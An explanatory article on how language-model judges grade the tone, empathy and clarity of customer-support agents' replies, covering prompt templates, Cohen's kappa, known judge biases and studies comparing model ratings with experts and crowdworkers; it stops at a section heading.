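# Language models as judges of tone and clarity in agent responses, and how far their scores can be trusted

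## How a language model grades tone and clarity

An AI agent is a system that converses with a user and can act through tools, for instance by issuing a refund. A company that uses one to serve customers wants to know whether the refund went through, and also whether the agent was polite and clear. Ordinary code cannot measure politeness or clarity, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model grade the conversation. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the grading model is the judge.

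Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, describes a typical case in which a support agent handles a refund request from a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", that the log contains three tool calls (verifying the customer's identity, refunding no more than $100, and sending a confirmation), and that the conversation stays within ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had fetched.

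An agent can issue a refund but be curt about it, or write a warm, clear message about a refund it never issued. The guide gives a similar example of an agent that announces a flight booking. The test of success there is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a grade for the announcement's wording can't establish.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code is the first choice for grading wherever it works, because it is fast and cheap to run, it gives the same answer every time, and a developer can trace why a reply failed. But it handles differences in wording poorly. If a developer tests for empathy by searching for "sorry", then "Sorry, but you should have read the terms" passes, and "That's three wrong orders in a row, I'd be annoyed too" fails. Searching for more phrases doesn't help much, because no fixed list covers every way of being kind or clear.

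Human graders can handle any wording, and Anthropic's guide treats their judgement as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid people $20 to judge 20 questions, or about a dollar a question. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three current, low-priced language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, with 5,003 verdicts per model. The most expensive model cost roughly $20 in total, or 0.4 cents a verdict. The cheapest cost under $2 and finished in about 14 minutes. The human task was bigger, because each person compared two whole conversations, but that hardly explains a price gap of more than 200 to one.

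A language model can read free text as a person does, and it costs only slightly more than grading with code. But according to the guide, its verdicts can change from one run to the next because the model samples its words, and developers have to calibrate its grades against human ones.

Language models therefore grade tone and clarity largely because the other options are less suitable. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, for extra validation. This advice is sensible on cost and feasibility, but it doesn't settle whether a model grades empathy the way people do. *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, tells readers to test a model grader's reliability before using it at scale.

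### One call to the judge, step by step

A judge needs no special machinery. The developer's program fills in a text template, sends it to a model and reads what comes back. Here is a short template for the clarity question in the refund case:

```
You are grading one quality of a customer-support conversation.

Criterion: Was the resolution clearly explained?

A language model can grade the clarity of an agent's messages about a refund as PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The grade is PASS if, after one reading, the customer would know what the agent decided, how much money is coming back, how, and when. It is FAIL if the customer would have to ask again about any of these, or if the agent's messages contradict each other. It is UNKNOWN if the transcript breaks off or does not show how the case ended.

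Grade only the clarity of the explanation. Ignore its length, its
warmth, and whether the customer liked the decision.

Transcript:
{transcript}

First give your reasoning in two or three sentences and quote the
words you relied on. Then write one final line:
VERDICT: PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN
```

The judge's only information about a case is the text that replaces the placeholder in its prompt, and developers differ in what they put there. In the sample tone prompt in Anthropic's documentation, the judge rates how empathetic (or patient, or professional) a reply is on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt includes the reply but leaves out the customer's message, which in one test case is an angry demand for a refund after a third botched order. The judge can therefore recognise sympathetic phrases but can't tell whether they answer this customer's complaint. Zheng and colleagues found a related problem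 with two-turn conversations. When they split a conversation across two prompts, the judge could misidentify which earlier answer a follow-up question referred to. Putting the full conversation into a single prompt greatly reduced these errors.

The template covers one criterion, and empathy is graded in a separate call with the same frame and a different rubric. The reply "I'm so sorry about this, I've taken care of everything!" is warm, but it gives the customer neither an amount nor a date. A judge that grades both qualities together may give it a higher clarity grade because it is warm. Psychologists documented this in human raters a century ago and named it the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities.

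A language model's verdict on one criterion can change when it grades other criteria in the same call. For *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent had open-weight models grade medical conversations against checklists, once with a separate call for each item and once with the whole list in a single call. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual items, but its complete set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. The models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical evaluation, so random variation does not explain the differences. The effect also appeared with a short list. On a set of general instructions with three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B's joint scores matched its separate ones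 70% of the time.

This shows that a verdict in a joint call depends partly on what else is judged in that call. It doesn't show that separate verdicts are more accurate, because the comparison was between two modes of the same model, not with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch compared both modes with human labels, using newer models, and the choice of mode did not change their main conclusions. So the better argument for one criterion per call is that the developer knows what the verdict refers to. The number of calls multiplies with the number of criteria, but the bill grows far more slowly.

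The lines after PASS, FAIL and UNKNOWN are the rubric, the written instructions for applying the criterion. Commercial rubrics are longer. *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, prints the full text of several judge prompts. The one for professional style and tone defines the quality, works through seven flawed versions of a sentence about a meeting, and suggests considering whether you would feel embarrassed for the writer if your employer sent the text to a customer. AWS designed the prompt to grade only language, so a patently incorrect answer still earns the top rating if its spelling, punctuation and genre are right.

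*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that a rubric helps a great deal in grading exams. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones when they had a rubric, but without it scores inflated and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the benefit came from one part of the rubric, the official answer to each question, and an apology has no official answer. A tone rubric has to rely on definitions and examples instead, so the exam result probably overstates how much a rubric would help a developer grade tone.

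The UNKNOWN option follows Anthropic's guide, which suggests letting the model decline to judge when it lacks the information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

The template puts the reasoning first and the verdict last. A language model writes in order, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot influence it. Anthropic's documentation reports that reasoning before the score improves grading, particularly for complex judgements, and recommends a model that "thinks" before it answers. The AWS prompt for tone also requires an explanation first, followed by one of five fixed answers, from "not at all" to "completely yes".

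**The parsed verdict.** Last, the developer's program finds the verdict in the reply and turns it into data. AWS maps its five answers to the numbers 0 to 4. This step can fail if the reply is in the wrong format. In 2023, Vicuna-13B, a small open model that Zheng and colleagues tried as a judge, made that error in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. Today a developer can impose a fixed structure on the reply. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking, does this with a schema in JSON, a standard data format, and its software retries a call up to three times. The schema lets the program read the verdict but doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct.

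Small choices in this code can distort the results. A sample grader in Anthropic's documentation looks for the word "correct" between two tags and counts every other reply as "incorrect", so a formatting error would be recorded as a bad answer. Rao and Callison-Burch exclude UNKNOWN replies when they compute accuracy. A developer who does the same should report how many there were, because a judge that abstains on hard conversations will have its accuracy measured only on the easier ones, which makes it higher.

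### Pass/fail, scores and comparisons

The refund template produces a pass or a fail. This is the simplest kind of pointwise grading, in which the judge grades one reply by itself. Pass/fail grading suits a release test, where somebody has to decide what is acceptable anyway, and it forces that person to write the standard down. According to Anthropic's guide, the standard should be clear enough that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

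A numerical scale lets a developer see tone improve from mediocre to good. A finer scale is less precise than it looks, however. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when asked for scores from 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three scales and reports that model scores matched human scores most closely on the scale from 0 to 5.

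In pairwise grading, the judge compares two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works naturally for comparing an old version of an agent with a new one. However, it doesn't show whether either version is good enough, and the number of pairs grows quickly as versions are added. Ten versions make 45 pairs.

It is less clear whether comparisons are more trustworthy than scores. The GPT-5 study ran both on the same 7,000 pairs, and the comparisons revealed differences where the coarse scores were tied. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that comparisons can also exaggerate differences. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two sets of answers an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points apart, respectively, on a ten-point scale, and these gaps were too small to be statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when asked to choose, and on many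 questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again.

These findings are compatible, because a comparison can reveal a small real difference but can also produce a preference where there is no difference. Allowing ties is only a partial remedy, since GPT-5 had that option and almost always preferred one response. A developer who compares two perfectly polite agents may well get a preference that reflects no real difference, and should check that it holds up when the comparison is repeated before acting on it.

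### The MT-Bench study

Much of this practice goes back to 2023. In March, the group behind Vicuna, an open chatbot, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers, and others copied the idea. In June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) described human preference as the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". In the paper by Zheng and colleagues, the group tried to find out whether a language model's grades could substitute for human judgments.

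MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 judged the same answers. Votes also came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public can chat with two anonymous models at once and choose between them.

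On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. With ties counted, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people, against a chance level of 33%. This strong result made model judges respectable. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person the model's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

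GPT-4 appears to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. In the paper's appendix, the majority vote agreed with individual voters 90% of the time, excluding ties. That is a fairer ceiling, and GPT-4's 85% fell short of it. The 85% also leaves out every case in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, because the researchers counted those reversals as ties. Of 1,343 first-turn votes, 859 remained. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

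The paper also named the weaknesses that later work keeps returning to:

- *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Given two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. The problem was worse on open-ended material: consistency was 42% for writing questions and 86% for maths. The authors' remedy was to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice.
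- *Verbosity bias* is a preference for length. The researchers padded 23 answers by restating a list that the answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 fell for it 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%.
- *Self-enhancement bias* is a preference for the judge's own writing. Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher than people did and GPT-4 one 10% higher, but the authors thought their data too thin to establish the effect.
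- Judges also graded maths poorly, even problems they could solve. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 once the prompt included a reference solution.

All these models are long obsolete, and the numbers should not be read as a description of current judges. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper about personalised emotional support, still uses the human agreement figures of 63% and 81% as the reference point for its own judges. This is an odd choice, because the MT-Bench voters were choosing the better overall answer to requests such as a travel blog post or an algebra problem. The MT-Bench paper lists as a limitation that it combined all the dimensions of helpfulness into one preference. How often graduate students agree about such answers is weak evidence of how often people agree that a message is comforting or that a refund policy is clear.

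### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Zheng and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias by putting three worked examples of good judging into the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. They warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, whether they come from a second run or a second rater. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, a judge that passes every reply containing the word "sorry" would be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of empathy.

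Model judges can be unreliable on matters of taste. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports how consistently panels of models and panels of people scored the same items, on an index where 1 is perfect. The panels were about equally consistent when scoring the toxicity of a text, at 0.96 for models and 0.95 for people. For the quality of a summary, the index was 0.57 for models and 0.93 for people.

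Developers usually check a judge's validity by comparing its verdicts with human ones. The obvious statistic, the percentage of verdicts that match, can be very misleading. Suppose people read 100 replies from a decent support agent and accept 90. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it catches none of the 10 replies they rejected.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two raters achieved:

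κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each passed and failed replies at their usual rates without looking at them. The undiscriminating judge passes every reply and people accept 90%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

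Now take a second judge, which passes 86 of the 90 good replies and fails 6 of the 10 bad ones:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The verdicts match on 86 + 6 = 92 replies. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The two judges have similar raw agreement, 90% and 92%, but kappa shows that only the second can tell good replies from bad.

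Rao and Callison-Burch tested three low-priced language models as judges on a set of assistant replies. The models matched the human labels between 39% and 55% of the time, while a rule that ignored the text and always predicted the same levels matched them 60% of the time. Agreement on this set, measured by a version of kappa for graded scales, averaged 0.66 between judges but only 0.31 between judges and human labels. A developer who checked one model's grades against another's would have been wrongly reassured.

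*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low while raw agreement is high if one label dominates. If the second judge kept the same error rates but graded a better agent, one whose replies people accept 98 times in 100, raw agreement would rise to about 95% and kappa would fall to about 0.30. Kappa would fall because there would be fewer bad replies to catch, so the judge's occasional false alarms would be more numerous relative to its correct catches. A kappa is hard to interpret without the table of counts behind it. From that table, a developer can also calculate the judge's sensitivity, the rate at which it passes good replies, and its specificity, the rate at which it fails bad ones.

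## Judging empathy and politeness: models compared with experts and crowdworkers

Kappa measures how closely a judge agrees with human labels, but not how much agreement is possible. Two sensible people can differ over whether a message is empathetic, so a judge that contradicts one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A fair test has to measure how closely people agree with each other about the same messages and check whether the model agrees with them as closely.

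The most thorough test of this kind is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Northwestern University and its collaborators. Three experts, a larger number of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and three language models graded the same 200 conversations. The models came close to the experts and did much better than the crowdworkers. Northwestern's press release, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), says that models judged empathy "almost as well as human experts". This study is the strongest evidence for using language models to judge tone, and it mostly holds up, although the comparison slightly favours the models.

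### The conversations and the graders

In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own framework, a set of questions for grading empathy:

- *Empathetic Dialogues* contains short chats between crowdworkers. Its three questions cover empathy in general, relevance and fluency.
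- *EPITOME* contains replies to posts in mental health forums on Reddit. Its three questions ask whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the person's experiences and communicates an understanding of them.
- *Perceived Empathy* contains written replies to a personal story. Its nine questions include how understood, validated or cared for the reply would make the person feel.
- *Lend an Ear* contains four-minute exchanges about a trouble at work. Three of its six questions are about faults, namely giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions.

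That makes 21 questions, which the paper calls sub-components. Each expert and each model gave 1,050 ratings, answering each question once for every conversation in that question's dataset.

The experts were three of the paper's authors, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They worked independently, with brief instructions and the same questions as the crowdworkers. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. Their prompt was much longer than the refund template. It used examples to explain several principles of supportive conversation, such as acknowledging a feeling before offering a solution, and then gave three conversations with experts' scores. The main results come from Gemini, which had to reply with only a number.

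### Agreement on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a five-point scale, that makes a 4 against a 5 as bad as a 1 against a 5. Kumar and colleagues therefore used weighted kappa, which squares the distance between the two scores, so that a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points counts as 16:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

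Suppose two raters each use all five scores equally often. They give the same score to half of the conversations and differ by one point on the other half, so the average squared gap is 0.5. If their scores were unrelated, it would be 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. Ordinary kappa for the same ratings is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.38.

Weighted kappa is more sensible for empathy, because the difference between a 4 and a 5 is often a matter of taste. But a judge can have a high weighted kappa and still give 3 where people give 4, so it would fail acceptable replies in a release test that requires a 4. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, and converted the seven-point scale into a yes or no at every possible cut-off. The F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, ranged from 45 to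 95 out of 100 on the same ratings, depending on the cut-off.

### How close the model came

The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Between Gemini and the experts it was 0.60, and between the crowd and the experts 0.33. Results for individual questions varied a great deal:

| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
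| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Communicating an understanding of them | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy, as one broad question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini's kappa was higher than that of the median pair of experts on ten questions, lower on ten and equal on one. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. The correlation between these two levels of agreement across the 21 questions was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers.

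The two weak results in the table matter for customer service. A developer who asks a judge to rate "empathy" from 1 to 5 is asking something close to the broad question, on which Gemini did clearly worse than the experts. A tone check should also catch a support agent that brushes off an angry customer. In one example from the paper, the experts marked a reply beginning "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Having only a few dismissive conversations would lower any kappa on this question, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. All three models scored 0.14 or lower on dismissing emotions, according to the paper's supplement.

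The supplement gives a second set of figures for every question, which are less favorable to the models overall. The median is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for reasoning before the score, the median rose to 0.57 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-4o but fell to 0.48 for Gemini. Asking for reasoning first, as is usually advised, may therefore help with judging empathy, but developers should test it on the model they plan to use.

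### Visible markers and hidden intentions

Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question inviting the other person to say more or a piece of advice. Kappa between experts was 0.69 or higher for the two items about asking questions and the two about giving advice. It was much lower for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person. Kumar and colleagues explain that graders have to guess at this because a transcript doesn't show what the writer intended or what the reader felt.

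The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every question. Experts agreed fairly well (0.66) about how much effort a writer had put into a reply, although effort is no more visible than intention. They agreed less (0.43) about whether someone had used paraphrasing to show understanding, although a paraphrase is visible in the text. Perhaps graders took length as a sign of effort but had different ideas of what counts as a paraphrase. If so, agreement depends on whether graders share a cue, which a rubric can supply.

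This favours specific questions when judging a support agent. "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's complaint before explaining the procedure?" is easier to grade consistently than "Did the agent care?" But the specific question may cover only part of what the developer wanted to know. For example, an agent could pass every time by opening each reply with the same acknowledgement.

### Experts as the benchmark

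There is no answer key for empathy, so Kumar and colleagues used agreement between experts as the standard a judge should reach, rather than treating any one expert's score as the truth. If experts can't agree on a question, the question may be flawed, and no judge can be expected to answer it well. A judge that differs from the experts when they do agree has missed something that people can see.

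Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the *Lend an Ear* conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap. A developer who checks a judge against cheap labels from untrained people may therefore reject a good judge or tune it to be more lenient.

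But experts may not be the right standard for every purpose. In *Perceived Empathy*, the people who had told their stories also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions where a comparison was possible, experts agreed with these people less than crowdworkers did, with a median kappa of 0.11 compared with 0.33. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the people seeking support and the crowdworkers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, found that ordinary participants reliably recognised replies that met criteria like the experts' as more expressive of empathy. That makes it less likely that experts and the public have entirely different ideas of empathy. Still, a company that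 wants to know whether its customers felt heard has to ask some of them, because a judge's agreement with experts doesn't measure how customers felt.

### Does 0.60 against 0.58 mean the model equals an expert?

The two figures come from different comparisons. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores. A median reduces the effect of any one expert's unusual scores, so this favours the model, much as the method of counting agreement favoured GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study.

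A rough calculation suggests how much a model's agreement score rises when it is compared with the median of three experts instead of a single expert. Suppose each expert's score is a shared judgement plus an independent error of the same typical size, and that any two experts agree at 0.58. A fourth, equally good expert would then agree with the median of the three at about 0.66. On the same assumptions, Gemini's 0.60 against the median corresponds to about 0.53 against a single expert. Real errors don't fit these assumptions exactly, and the 0.58 and 0.60 are both medians over very different questions, but Gemini probably agreed with the experts slightly less than they agreed with each other.

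Real data show the same effect. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined ratings of how coherent summaries were, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The model Mistral Large reached 0.49 against the median of three human raters but 0.42 against one rater.

On the question about communicating understanding, Gemini's kappa of 0.59 is about twice the experts' 0.29, but this gap doesn't show that the model is far better than the experts. The experts' figure is low because one of them read the question differently. The other two agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median of three scores tends to follow the two that are close together, so Gemini's kappa reflects agreement with the reading that two experts shared.

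Even a useless judge can seem reliable when people disagree about the labels. If two people give different labels, a third label chosen at random can't lower the agreement, because it matches either one of them or neither. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that random labels could appear to agree with people better than people agreed with each other, as long as enough of the items were disputed. They saw a similar pattern with a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on a task where five people had decided whether one sentence followed from another. Overall, alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the model and the majority label. On the most disputed 16% of items, alpha was 0.04 between people and 0.37 for the model. On the 58% where all five people agreed, it was 1.00 between people and 0.83 for the model.

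That last comparison sets a harsh standard for the model. The researchers selected those items because the five people had agreed on them, so the human figure had to be 1.00. A sixth person would probably have scored below that too. But the researchers sensibly advise developers to report a judge's results separately for replies on which people agree and replies on which they don't.

Applying this advice to each question in the empathy study strengthens the case for model judges. On ten questions, the median pair of experts agreed at 0.59 or better. Gemini scored between 0.53 and 0.86 on those questions, with nine scores at 0.60 or more. Random or careless grading can't produce those results. Matching the median is weak evidence for a judge on questions where the experts themselves were inconsistent.

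The result has two other limitations. Gemini's prompt included the researchers' account of good empathic communication and examples scored by experts, so a model given only a one-line request for an empathy score may not perform as well. The 21 questions also amount to fewer than 21 separate tests, because the experts' answers to eight of the nine *Perceived Empathy* questions overlapped so heavily that each question added little to the others. The overlap could be a halo effect, or feeling "seen" and feeling "understood" could be nearly the same thing.

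### Replies written by AI

People wrote all the supportive messages in the empathy study, but a developer wants to grade an agent's replies, and AI-written messages differ in style. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected feedback from people and three language models on performances such as a poem or a presentation. The models hedged more than people, even in positive feedback, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart about 83% of the time. A judge that grades human messages well might therefore score fluent, careful AI prose too highly.

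This happened in a study of Japanese conversations about chronic illness. She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *EmplifAI*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 100 dialogues from each of several models on a five-point scale. Three crowdworkers rated each dialogue from the four models below. The figures are for general empathy:

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Judge's average | People's average | Correlation |
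|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | none possible |
| A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, after training on the dataset | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, after training on the dataset | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

The judge gave every o3-pro dialogue a perfect 5, so its scores for that model couldn't correlate with people's. People rated o3-pro and the DeepSeek model almost identically, but the judge scored o3-pro three quarters of a point higher. For the other three models, the judge's scores correlated moderately or strongly with people's. The judge also scored the weak models lower than people did and the strong ones higher, which exaggerated the differences between them.

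The researchers read the dialogues with the largest disagreements and found that o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and constructive, but tended to point out what the patient had done wrong and suggest how to fix it. The human raters wanted the replies to acknowledge the patient's distress first. These raters were crowdworkers, whose judgement the Northwestern study gives reason to doubt. But crowdworkers in that study usually erred by scoring too generously, which can't explain why the raters here scored o3-pro lower than the judge did. This result matters to developers with a polished agent, because a judge that gives everything top marks can't show whether the next version is better.

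A second study of AI-written replies is more encouraging. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five chatbots talk to simulated users who became more upset and defensive as the conversation went on. GPT-4o scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and three trained annotators who were not authors graded 70 of the dialogues with the same rubric. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' average, which measures how similarly they rank the dialogues, was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for respectful tone, 0.38 for being specific and engaging, and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

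The paper reports the reliability of the annotators' average as 0.68 for tone and 0.72 for empathy, where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a fourth annotator of the same quality would have correlated with that average at about 0.53 for tone and 0.58 for empathy. GPT-4o was therefore about as good as a fourth annotator on tone and perhaps slightly better on empathy, but on ethical guidance it was well below the 0.54 that a fourth annotator would have reached. This supports the Northwestern result with AI-written text and suggests that tone is one of the easier qualities for a model to judge.

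The sample was small, however, and the chatbots differed widely. GPT-4o gave the weakest chatbot an average score of 4.6 for respectful tone and the strongest 8.4. Ranking such a mixed group is much easier than telling apart two versions of the same agent. Spearman's correlation also ignores how harshly a judge scores, because a judge that scored every dialogue two points lower than people did would still rank them in the same order.

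### A politeness judge on unfamiliar labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested a judge that names the kind of politeness in a message. They needed it for a study of AI agents playing Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. The categories come from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, and a support agent that needs a better photo of a damaged parcel could use any of them:

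- *Bald on-record*: "Send another photo."
- *Positive politeness*, which builds rapport: "Let's get this sorted together. Could you send another photo?"
- *Negative politeness*, which reduces the imposition: "I'm sorry to trouble you, but would you mind sending another photo?"
- *Off-record*, which only hints: "The photo came out rather dark."

The judge, GPT Luna 5.6, labelled each message three times, and the researchers kept the majority label. It matched the human label on 91% of the 43 messages from the game (kappa 0.88), but on only 70% of the 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's dataset (kappa 0.59).

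Part of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the first set. Two of them labelled 52 messages, and the set kept only the 43 on which they agreed, so the 91% leaves out the hard cases. On all 52, the judge matched one researcher 42 times and the other 43 times, or a little over 80%. That is still a good result, because the two researchers agreed with each other about as often.

Another part comes from information that the labellers had and the judge did not. Zhao and Hawkins's scenarios include the speaker's true opinion of the performance, rated from zero to three hearts, but the judge saw only the remark. If a speaker privately gives a recital zero hearts and says "It was interesting", the remark is a veiled criticism, so the label is off-record. Without the hearts, the remark reads as a plain statement. Of the 14 off-record items, the judge labelled one correctly and 11 as bald.

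This difference in information, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can't account for all of it. Without the 14 off-record items, the judge's accuracy is still only 78%. Most of the remaining errors were polite remarks that the judge labelled bald. Differences in the labelling method probably explain some of these. Zhao and Hawkins had two language models propose up to three labels for each word or phrase, then corrected the labels by hand. The politeness judge had to choose one label for the whole message and was told not to rely on isolated markers such as hedges. A mostly blunt remark with one softening word could reasonably get different labels under the two methods. Zhao and Hawkins say that other researchers might have labelled many cases differently.

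So the 70% accuracy reflects both the judge's mistakes and differences in what the labels mean, and the figure alone can't separate them. The same can happen when a company tests a model that judges its support agent. If the human labellers can read notes on the customer's account but the judge is given only the transcript, some of the disagreements between them will come from the missing notes, and rewriting the rubric won't remove those.

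## Judging clarity: model scores compared with human readers

Empathy has no answer key, but clarity partly does. A company can ask customers when their refund will arrive and count how many get it right. Few studies of clarity go that far, and the word covers three different things:

- *Simple wording* means short sentences and common words. A program can measure it from the text alone.
- *Perceived clarity* is a reader's impression that a text is easy to follow. Researchers measure it by asking for a rating.
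- *Comprehension* is what the reader understood. Measuring it takes questions with right and wrong answers.

Suppose an agent writes, "We have put the credit on your account." The wording is simple and most customers would call the message clear, but some will expect money in their bank account and others will expect a balance to spend in the shop.

A model judge reads a text and rates it, so its clarity score is closest to a measure of perceived clarity. There is much less evidence on whether the score also predicts how well readers understand the text.

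### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Long before language models, researchers measured readability with formulas that count features of the wording. One of the best known, Flesch-Kincaid, estimates the US school grade a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The message "Your refund went out today. It should reach your card by Friday." has 12 words, 2 sentences and 15 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is therefore 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59, or 1.5, which supposedly means a seven-year-old could read it.

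The formula uses only those two ratios, so the message would still get 1.5 if the words of each sentence were in reverse order. "We have put the credit on your account" gets 2.3 even though it is ambiguous. If the agent adds "which means that you can spend it in our shop but cannot withdraw it as cash", the sentence becomes clearer, but its grade rises to 7.5 because it is longer.

Researchers fitted the traditional readability formulas to people's results on reading tests (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*). Difficult texts tend to have long words and sentences, but that tendency is a weak guide to the clarity of one short message, where a definition or an example can matter more than the length of the words.

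Researchers still rely on these formulas. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had panels of models and human experts check whether summaries of cancer research were faithful to their sources. For readability they used only Flesch Reading Ease, a related formula in which higher scores mean easier text. Model-written plain-language summaries had a median score of 42.3, compared with 28.8 for human-written ones, and they concluded that the model-written summaries were more readable. The two sets covered different articles, and no readers rated the readability of either set.

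### Models and formulas against readers' ratings

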